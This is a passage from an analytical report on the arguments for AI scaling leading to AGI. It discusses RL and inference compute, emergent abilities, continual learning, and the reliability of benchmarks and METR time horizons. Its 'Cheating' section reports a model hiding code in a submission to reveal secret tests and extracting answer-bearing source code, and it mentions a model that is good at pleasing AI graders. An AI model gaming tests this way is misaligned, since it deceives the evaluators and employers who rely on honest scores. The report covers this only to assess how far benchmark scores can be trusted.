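That would leave inference as the main way to use more compute. Ord argues that extra inference compute gives a model more time to solve a problem without making the model more intelligent, and that users pay for it every time. He found that most of the gain from turning one of Anthropic's Claude models into a reasoning model came from reasoning about 30 times longer, which also made each answer about 30 times more expensive. But Sutton would count search at inference as one of the general methods that scale, and a model that solves a problem only after long reasoning has still solved it.

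In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, accepts that inference is often the cheaper choice for problems a model can already solve. But RL can also teach a model to solve problems that it could not have solved before with any amount of inference. Epoch AI adds that the price of a given level of capability falls quickly, that the data on RL scaling are thin, and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

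Ord's figure of a million is best read as a rough estimate, because it combines three uncertain conversions and relies heavily on one kind of mathematics test and one company's graphs. His point about cost is better supported, because increases in RL were cheap only while RL was a small part of the budget.

### The state of pretraining

Ord wrote in November 2025 that pretraining had "stalled", but Amodei said three months later that it was still producing gains. They may mean different things, since Ord is interested in whether bigger runs are worth their cost, while Amodei was saying that they still help. Developers often keep their training curves confidential, so in late 2026 outsiders must judge pretraining mainly from what companies say and from finished models, whose abilities also reflect RL, inference compute and better algorithms.

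### How far the curves support continuation

The claim that scaling trends will continue has strong support in the case of loss. The training runs for GPT-3 and Chinchilla each tested predictions at about a hundred times the scale of earlier runs, and the trends broadly held. Another tenfold or hundredfold increase in scale, with enough new data of similar quality, would very likely lower the loss at least somewhat.

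Returns can shrink even as models keep improving. By Chinchilla's original formula, the first hundredfold increase in compute beyond Chinchilla lowers the loss by about 0.12 nats, and the next by about 0.06. If each reduction is worth more than the last, as Gwern's account of the final bits suggests, progress could remain fast. If each is worth the same or less, progress per unit of compute will slow, even if the loss keeps falling as the formula predicts.

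The evidence is weaker for RL because the public tests are shorter and mostly cover tasks with checkable answers. Someone who expects scaling to continue mainly through RL therefore cannot rely on pretraining's long record, and needs evidence that RL's performance ceilings keep rising with better models and training recipes.

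## Whether missing abilities will come from scale without new ideas

The fourth of the six beliefs is that AI systems will gain the abilities they now lack without fundamentally new ideas. The main support for this belief is that critics named things language models could not do, and larger models could later do many of them. People with short timelines expect the remaining gaps to close in the same way.

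Some missing abilities have come from scale, but people tend to remember the gaps that closed, so a list written before the outcome was known is a fairer test. Sutskever's February 2016 list of unsolved problems included learning without labels, transfer between tasks, and learning over a lifetime. Pretraining on text has since gone a long way towards solving the first two, but ten years later developers still have no standard way to make a model do the third.

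Some remaining gaps may also differ in kind from those that have closed. Training strengthens an ability only if the ability lowers the loss or earns a reward. In-context learning helps a network predict the rest of a document, so pretraining strengthens it. But remembering in June what a colleague taught it in January doesn't lower a model's loss in ordinary pretraining, and a larger run of the same kind wouldn't change that.

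### What counts as a new idea

Developers did more than add compute between GPT-3 and the models of 2026. Whether scale was enough depends on whether their other changes count as new ideas. On a strict reading, a new idea is any change of method that more compute alone would not have produced. On a loose reading, only a new principle of learning counts, and applying a known method to language models is engineering.

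| Addition | What it involves | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Further training on examples of instructions and good responses | New idea | Not new, because it is ordinary training on labelled examples |
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers | New idea, though a prompt can be enough to trigger it | Not new, because pretraining had already produced the ability |
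| RL on verifiable tasks | Reward for answers that pass an automatic check | New idea | Not new, because RL had already trained programs to play Go and Dota |
| Tool use | The model calls a search engine or runs code and reads the result | New idea | Not new, because it connects a model to existing software |

Under a strict definition of scaling, scale alone did not produce today's systems. Nobody knows how far pretraining alone would have gone, because developers added other methods before finding out. So far, gaps have closed through scale plus a useful invention every year or two. This pattern still supports short timelines if inventions keep coming, but that forecast differs from one that needs no inventions.

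On the loose reading, the belief has held up so far, but it may be impossible to disprove, because almost every invention builds on earlier work. Even the transformer used a form of attention that researchers had already tried in translation systems. A supporter of scaling could describe any future breakthrough as an application of something older.

Fixing a date in advance removes most of this freedom. From here on, an ability needs a new idea if no method shown to work by that date, even on a small scale, would produce it with more compute, data and engineering. By this test, RL was not a new idea in 2020, because OpenAI Five and AlphaGo had already shown it working. This test is close to the loose reading, and it fits the word "fundamentally" in the sufficiency claim. It also fits Amodei's memo, which listed RL among the objectives that could scale. Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis is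 closer to the strict reading.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of score

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples among these abilities. Models do no better than chance on such tasks until they reach a certain size, and then do much better.

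Emergence gives supporters of scaling a reason for hope, because an ability that today's models lack entirely might appear in the next one. But they can't use emergence to predict which ability will appear, or when.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tasks. Suppose models of increasing size do sums with ten-digit answers. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

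| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 5.9 | 0.5% |
| 69% | 6.9 | 2.4% |
| 79% | 7.9 | 9.5% |
| 89% | 8.9 | 31% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Each model is ten percentage points more accurate per digit than the one before. Counting correct digits therefore shows a straight line, but counting only perfect answers shows very little improvement and then a leap. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI adds that nobody had claimed emergent abilities for large vision models, which researchers usually score less strictly. When Schaeffer scored a vision model just as strictly, an apparent leap appeared there too.

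Other researchers dispute how much this explains. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* criticises the test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. The test divides the total improvement by a typical step between neighbouring models. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5, too low to count as emergence, although the last step is plainly a jump.

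*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the explanation on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, by replacing accuracy with two scores that change smoothly: the probability a model gives to the correct choice, and the squared error of its probabilities. Both scores still improved sharply once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores but still reports discontinuous behaviour in small models. The choice of score therefore explains many of the jumps, but probably not all.

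Even where the explanation works, the jump matters to users, because someone who needs a correct sum cares about the last column of the table. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues do not object to such scores. They argue that a researcher who also tracks a smoother measure can anticipate the jump. For addition, this measure is accuracy per digit, but nobody has a comparable measure for planning a research project.

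### How predictable single tasks are

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested whether benchmark scores could be predicted from compute. It used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its size and training data, then fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to benchmark score. To test the method, it held out the stronger models' results and predicted them from the weaker models' results. For average scores on MMLU and a hard subset of BIG-Bench, predictions across a tenfold increase in compute were off by 6 percentage points on average. Individual tasks were harder to predict, with errors below 10% for more than half of them but much larger errors for a few.

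*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that a simple curve relating pretraining loss to task score fit closely for only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as scale increased, changed direction, rose sharply only at larger scales, or were too noisy or flat to extrapolate.

Lourie and colleagues found that the same task could behave differently in two studies. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, improved steadily in one study but rose and fell in the other, which gave models fewer answers to choose from. Some of this irregularity probably comes from how the experiments were set up. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models were too similar in loss, while the other found a trend across a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues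 suggest that better methods may make predictions of task performance more reliable.

The two results are compatible. Averaging over many tasks cancels out much of the irregularity, so a forecast of the average can be good while a forecast for any one task is poor.

Scores can even fall before they rise. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists both inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse, and U-shaped scaling, in which performance falls and then recovers. In the hindsight neglect test, a model must decide whether a bet was a good one, given the odds. Larger models increasingly judged the bet by its outcome instead, but OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had reversed the trend. A falling score therefore does not prove that a method has reached its limit. But GPT-4 also received further training after pretraining, so scale may not fully explain the reversal.

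This evidence supports a forecast that larger models will do better on average at tasks like the ones they already attempt. It is much less useful for predicting abilities that no model has, because Epoch AI's method works only after scores have begun to rise. Forecasters have to look at what each of those abilities requires.

### Learning from few examples

People need far less data than language models do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in twenty years. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly 5,000 times as much text, and developers have since trained models on much more.

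Patel raised this with Amodei in their 2026 interview, borrowing from Sutton's case against language models. Companies were paying for purpose-built RL environments, practice versions of software such as Excel, Slack or a web browser in which a model tries tasks and gets a score. Patel argued that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data, compute and custom environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. To him, the need for them suggests that current systems lack that core and that developers are "scaling the wrong thing".

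Amodei agreed that there is a real puzzle but guessed that it doesn't matter. A model starts from random weights, while a human brain starts with structure from evolution, so he places pretraining and RL somewhere between evolution and a person's learning over a lifetime. He places in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning, and thinks models are already very good at it. On this account, a person who learns from a few examples is building on what evolution provided, so the fair comparison is with what a trained model learns from its prompt.

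One weakness of the comparison with evolution is that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while Chinchilla's weights take up about 140 gigabytes. So evolution cannot have passed down anything like a language model's store of facts. It could have passed down a better learning algorithm, which critics think the models lack.

Patel also objected that if in-context learning already makes models quick learners, there should be no need to train them on Slack. Amodei answered that Anthropic wants enough variety in its training environments for the model to generalise to skills it has not practised, so it does not try to cover every skill. This happened with text when GPT-2 was trained on a broad range of web pages instead of the narrow fiction used for GPT-1. RL began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks.

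Outsiders could test Amodei's answer by tracking how much special practice a model needs to master each new program or type of work. If RL generalises as pretraining did, that amount should keep falling. If developers have to keep building environments for every profession, Patel's objection becomes much stronger. Amodei did not offer measurements of this. A continued need for so much data would not by itself rule out AGI, because a developer can pay for the training once and then run many copies of the model. It would matter most where data are scarce, such as in a new scientific field or in work that depends on the habits of a single company.

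### Learning on the job

Continual learning is the clearest remaining gap. According to The Decoder, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) listed its absence among the basic shortcomings of current designs in March 2025, along with weak long-term planning and the lack of a structured memory for past events. A model could keep learning if its weights were updated while people used it, but a network that trains on new material tends to lose older skills, because the same weights store both.

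Patel said he had spent years trying to build language-model tools for his own work, such as one for picking the best clips from a transcript. The models did "a seven-out-of-ten job", but he couldn't help them improve as he could a human employee, so he still hired people.

Amodei sees two ways around the problem that don't require a new way of learning. Models know far more than any one person, which might make up for much of what they can't learn later, and they can also read what they need. He said engineers rarely complain to him that Claude hasn't worked at the company for a year, because it can read the codebase directly. Patel replied that code is unusual because the codebase serves as a memory outside the model, while much of what his video editors know isn't written down.

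How far reading can replace experience depends partly on context length, the amount of text a model can consider at once. Patel recalled that it grew from about 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, then stayed in roughly the same range for two years. Users also reported that models performed worse with very long contexts. Amodei spoke of contexts of a million tokens, which would take a person days or weeks to read. Patel thought six months of experience might need 10 or 100 million tokens.

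Amodei called longer contexts an engineering problem, not a research problem. A model must store intermediate results for every token in its context, which fills GPU memory. He attributed the drop in quality to training models on short contexts and then running them on longer ones. If he is right, this route needs no new idea under the definition above. But a longer context helps only if someone has recorded the relevant experience and the model can tell which parts matter.

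Supporters of scaling have also predicted that learning through the weights will come by itself. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern expected continual learning to be "something that just happens naturally" once developers trained large models on a continuous stream of data. He later added that scaling research still strongly supported this but that nobody was using it in practice. The prediction has therefore not had a public test at full scale. The lack of a product does not refute it, since companies may keep weights fixed for other reasons, such as the cost of maintaining and testing a separate model for each customer.

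Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that agents always need to keep learning. An agent is part of its world, so the world always contains more than the agent can store. They construct a setting in which any agent that stops learning, however large, does worse than it could. This challenges the hope that a big enough model could learn everything in advance.

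They also built a task that measures how much better an agent predicts when it keeps learning than a copy that has stopped. Deep nonlinear networks, the broad family that includes language models, struggled to keep this advantage. Simpler linear networks kept it and did better as they grew. The task was artificial, so a large pretrained model might not fail in the same way, but the result suggests that more capacity may not be enough without a change to the network or its learning rule. The argument doesn't require the learning to happen in the weights. A model that keeps adding to its notes is also changing its internal state, though its room for notes is limited.

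Among the disputed abilities, the case for needing a new idea is strongest for learning on the job, at least if AGI must match an employee who improves over years. Amodei is betting that long contexts and broad knowledge will make such learning less important. A system that became steadily more useful to one employer over several months, without retraining by its developer, would do much to settle the question.

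### Reliability over long tasks

The arithmetic of the ten-digit sum also applies to long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 37% of tasks with 100 steps. To complete 90% of them, it needs to get about 99.9% of steps right.

If errors are independent, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish with the same success rate. Steady gains in accuracy from scaling could therefore take a model from short errands to whole projects without any new idea.

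Success half the time is a low standard for most jobs. Suppose a system has a 50% time horizon of ten hours and a constant chance of failure per hour. It would finish 90% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and 99% of tasks that take about nine minutes. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led the self-driving team at Tesla, called this problem a "march of nines" when he spoke to Patel in October 2025. In his experience, going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%.

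Errors in real work are not independent, which can make long tasks easier or harder to complete. People often notice their mistakes and go back to fix them. A model that can do the same could complete long tasks despite frequent errors, but one that misunderstands the assignment will fail however carefully it carries out each step. Critics who think reliability needs a new idea usually have such misunderstandings in mind. One reply is that RL on longer tasks rewards a model for recovering from its mistakes, as long as something can check the final result.

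The best evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from software development, and it is mixed. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers working on code they already knew felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. Amodei answered that the benefits inside Anthropic were unmistakable and that some of its engineers no longer wrote any code. In early 2026, he estimated that coding models sped up the company's work by 15 to 20% overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

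The study covered tools that developers have since replaced, and Amodei was judging his own company's product, so neither figure establishes how reliable the models of late 2026 are. Measured time horizons have lengthened greatly since GPT-4, which would be hard to explain if reliability needed something that current methods could not provide. But even by Amodei's figures, the models are more a helpful tool than a replacement for an engineer. He distinguishes writing 90% of the lines of code, which he calls a weak criterion, from completing 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters with longer timelines should revise their assumptions if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks.

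### Physical skill

The argument that physical skill needs something new comes from the idea that intelligence depends on having a body. AAAI (2025) sets it out in a chapter of its panel's report. Text leaves out knowledge that writers assume everyone shares, such as what happens when someone tilts a full cup. A system that only reads or watches also tends to learn which things occur together, while one that acts can learn what causes what by trying things and seeing what happens.

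The chapter concedes, however, that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about causes, and it finds no intrinsic obstacle to robots with human-level abilities. It says researchers may already have some or most of the components. It mentions robots that learn by RL over very large numbers of trials and work on using language models to write plans for robots, but leaves open whether current techniques can train a robot from start to finish.

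People who expect scaling to work usually reply that robotics lacks data. The internet has trillions of words but no comparable record of what hands feel and do. In a 2022 essay, Gwern put his hopes in a larger version of Gato, a DeepMind network that played games, captioned images and controlled a robot arm with one set of weights. He thought such a model might generalise remarkably well, but said that it might not. According to a note he added later, Google never tested this. After ChatGPT's success, it merged its AI laboratories and told them to build a competitor, and similar robotics projects have only recently begun to appear.

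He was more pessimistic about self-driving cars and predicted no major progress over the next two years, even if robotics improved. He argued that the largest models could not run inside a car and that safe driving required reliability too close to 100%. These objections are mainly about computing limits and reliability, and give no reason to think that driving requires a new principle of learning.

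There is little evidence on whether current methods will master physical skill. Short timelines may not depend on that skill, because this report defines AGI in terms of cognitive work. An AI that could do most office jobs but not fit a pipe would qualify. Anthropic's forecast does include an ability to interface with the physical world, but a system could do that by directing people or laboratory equipment, without dexterity of its own.

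### What researchers expect

Leading researchers disagree more about these missing abilities than about the systems themselves. Amodei thinks current methods may be enough to produce his "country of geniuses" and will at least get most of the way there.

Karpathy told Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He listed continual learning, computer use and general reasoning ability among the things agents lacked, and thought these problems were difficult but solvable. His estimate is about the longest that still counts as a short timeline, although many people in the industry took it as scepticism.

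Sutskever thinks the problem is more fundamental, because models generalise far worse than people. That would explain why they need so much data and fail oddly on simple work. In his November 2025 interview he called 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling" and said the field was returning to an "age of research", this time with very large computers. Yet he guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Someone can therefore believe that AGI needs a new idea and still expect it soon, if they think researchers, perhaps with help from AI, will find the idea quickly.

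Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP that larger language models alone would not lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He wants researchers to build world models, systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the effects of their actions. His statement does not rule out using language models as one part of a larger system.

In the published summary of the AAAI's survey, 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. This is a stronger claim than LeCun's because it covers all current approaches, not only language models.

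The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. About 67% were mainly affiliated with a university and 19% with a corporate laboratory, and just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which themes to answer questions on. Slightly more than 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on robotics and embodiment, so the 76% may be a share of considerably fewer than 475 people. The respondents were volunteers from one association and may not represent AI researchers in general.

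The researchers surveyed also expected human-level reasoning to need symbolic techniques, such as explicit logic, with 61.8% putting the minimum share at 50% or more. A few months after the AAAI published the survey, language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing their proofs in ordinary language. Competition mathematics is only one kind of reasoning, but the result counts against that expectation.

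The survey is still good evidence that many specialists doubted the sufficiency claim in early 2025, but it is less clear which methods they thought were insufficient. OpenAI had announced its first reasoning model only in September 2024, and respondents could have counted RL on verifiable tasks as either a current approach or a new one. Two researchers with the same expectations about the next ten years could therefore have given opposite answers.

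## Benchmark gains as evidence of general capability

The fifth of the six beliefs is that gains on benchmarks show real gains in capability. Forecasters need some way to judge how far current systems are from AGI. They cannot judge this from a loss curve, but benchmarks at least measure success at tasks that people find meaningful.

People with short timelines also point to patterns in the scores that are hard to dismiss. A model that beats its predecessor at chemistry questions usually beats it at coding and geometry too, as if one underlying ability were growing. When researchers have built tests to be too hard for current models, newer models have often scored well on them within a year or two. Some newer measures express a model's score as the time people need to do the tasks it can complete, which makes the score easier to compare with a job.

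### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can only distinguish between models within a narrow range of ability. Two weak models will both score zero on research mathematics, and two strong ones will both score nearly 100% on an old test of common sense. Epoch AI finds that the best models tend to reach the top of a benchmark's scale, or "saturate" it, within one to three years.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into one scale. They assumed that each model *m* has a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D*, and that

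score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(*C*_m − *D*_b)).

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope α sets how quickly scores rise around that point. A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the 1,324 known scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, because overlapping results allow models to be compared even if they were tested on different ones.

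On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would score about 1.5% and GPT-5 would score 50%. A model as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above GPT-4 would score 98.5%. Steady improvement can therefore appear on any one test as near-zero scores, then a sharp rise, then a plateau. The calculation does not use release dates, yet the capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year.

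Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026, Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a score of 167 and estimated that the frontier had gained about 14 points a year since September 2024.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their capability in human working time. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR's chart of time horizons as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors.

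METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. An AI agent, which is a model with tools for things like running code, then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve for the chance of success, which one can write as

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

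where *t* is the task's length for a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and β is 1, the agent should succeed 80% of the time on one-hour tasks and 20% of the time on 16-hour tasks.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues for measuring tasks by how long they take humans because this time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. Agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out a single step, so longer tasks tested this weakness.

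An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, and it usually finishes several times faster than a person. That success rate is an average, and the agent's chances vary widely from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

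The 50% horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. But the recent figures are very imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit was hard to find because METR had too few tasks that the model could not do. The next model to take the lead, Claude Mythos Preview, reached "at least" 16 hours, the point above which METR considered its measurements unreliable. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. Choices in the analysis also began to affect the results more, and when METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, some recent horizons fell by as much as 20%.

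METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons have been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

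The ECI and the time horizon agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. When the ECI was launched, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, which is close to METR's own figure. Linear growth in the ECI and exponential growth in the horizon can therefore describe the same progress. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two measures that have risen steadily over the same years will correlate strongly.

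### Two tests that fell quickly

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles so that stored knowledge would be of little help. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts players in small interactive environments without instructions, where they must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve every environment. When the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

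On the same day, the same model also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that supplies a model's inputs and carries out its actions. The foundation's standard harness works the same way for every company's models, while the other used features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. This difference in how software handled the model's memory accounted for about 37 percentage points, with no change to the model's weights.

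Someone with short timelines could say that Astra could already solve the puzzles but the standard harness kept it from doing so. A sceptic could answer that OpenAI's engineers supplied some of what the test was meant to measure, since keeping track of what one has learned is a large part of exploring an unfamiliar game. Either way, a score measures the model and its harness together. The 62.7% is the right figure to compare with earlier models. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, and the 99.9% is stronger evidence of general ability if the same context features also help with long tasks outside the test.

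FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from specialists. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

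These scores come from different versions of the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected set, with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections cannot explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the full set would be only about 9% on the rest.

Both cases are strong evidence against the idea that models can only repeat familiar answers. They are weaker evidence of how much closer AGI has come. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a modest gain in capability raises the score on a benchmark with a steep slope from almost zero to almost perfect. The ECI rose by 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which is fast but close to its usual rate, while scores on these two tests went from near zero to near perfect.

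### Whether there is one underlying ability

Ho and colleagues assumed for simplicity that each model has a single ability, though they acknowledge that no one number can cleanly capture what a model can do. Their index can show how well this assumption fits the scores, but it cannot prove that general ability exists. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

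A good fit could also arise because newer models tend to have more compute, better data and practice in more subjects. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both grow between the ages of four and fourteen, but bigger feet don't help children learn words. Similarly, a company might hire mathematicians to write problems for one part of training and programmers to build exercises for another, and scores in both maths and programming would rise even if neither kind of practice helped with the other.

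One way to separate the explanations is to compare models of similar overall strength. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that companies specialise. A better method would be to train a model on one kind of work and measure its progress on others. Amodei says Anthropic has seen such progress, but he has not published figures.

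Pretraining probably produces some general ability. Huang and colleagues found that, among models with no further training, average benchmark scores closely tracked how well the models compressed text. Gains from later training are less clear evidence of general ability, because developers can aim that training at whatever they want to improve.

The two explanations predict the same average score next year, but they differ on work that nobody has trained for or measured, which matters more for AGI. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but at very different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model could therefore be improving at almost everything and still have a time horizon thousands of times longer in one kind of work than in another.

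### Leaked answers and faulty questions

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer it was supposed to work out. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers have documented contamination across widely used tests.

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the best-known test of AI coding. It has 500 problems from real software projects, and a solution counts if it passes the project's automatic checks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and stopped treating it as a useful measure of coding ability. The audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI rated the benchmark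 "Flawed" in September.

Contamination makes a model look better than it is, while a broken check makes it look worse and can hide progress near the top of the scale. A score of 80% could therefore come from a model that has solved nearly every solvable problem or from one that remembers many of the answers.

Private questions are a partial remedy. The main ARC-AGI-3 results come from environments that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps private. Most FrontierMath problems are also unpublished, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems. FrontierMath results would be more convincing if scores were always reported separately for the problems OpenAI could see and those Epoch AI withheld.

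### Training aimed at the test

A developer can also raise scores without including any test answers in the training data, by training the model on thousands of exercises that resemble the test. The model becomes more skilled at those exercises. But people are mistaken if they assume it has improved equally at a much wider range of work, because the training improved its performance on the test more than on the rest of that work.

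Epoch AI accepts that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can overestimate some models when developers optimise them for particular benchmarks. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Combining many benchmarks reduces the problem, but it doesn't help if developers optimise for all the popular ones.

One sign that benchmark gains overstate general capability would be a model that scores well but disappoints its users. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a November 2026 review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes something like this. GPT-6.2 Astra got strong results and could solve extremely hard problems, but it often misjudged what the user wanted, and most of the feedback Mowshowitz collected was negative. He also found it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. However,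 user comments are a biased sample, and Mowshowitz, who has short timelines himself, thinks the model's intelligence is real but that it lacks wisdom.

### Tasks chosen because they can be scored

A benchmark can be an unrepresentative sample of tasks even if its questions never leaked into the training data and developers did not train models specifically for it. Benchmarks contain many programming and numerical tasks because it is easy to check whether a program runs or a number is right. RL training relies on the same kind of check, so models get the most practice on the sort of work that benchmarks measure best.

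In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin draws on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. For example, the tasks don't involve other people or agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs and reports that agents did worse on messier tasks. But the chart can overstate how well models do real work and still correctly show that they are improving.

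*Harder Than the Task* (2026) argues that work in organisations depends on coordination, on rules about who may approve what, and on how the organisation judges results. For example, a person who can write an excellent budget still has to find out which department's figures are out of date and who is allowed to correct them. The paper classified existing benchmarks by how much they include these organisational demands and found coverage "limited and uneven".

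METR's November update tested some of these doubts by including tasks that call for judgement, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tasks, but they show weakness in the same models that can finish a week of programming, and they come from the organisation whose chart did most to popularise the idea of fast progress.

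### Cheating

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had run on the same standard setup. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, the model hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal details of the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

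The estimated horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports a range from 11.3 hours to more than 270, and METR considered no value in that range reliable. The lowest estimate would put the model slightly behind Mythos Preview, while the highest would mean it can do tasks that take a person nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

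Finding such loopholes takes skill, so cheating is not good evidence that a model is weak. But a program that only tricks the checks is useless to an employer who needs it to work. METR uses software to look for cheating, then has several people review suspicious runs. Cheating gets harder to detect as tasks become longer and models become better at hiding what they did.

### What the scores measure

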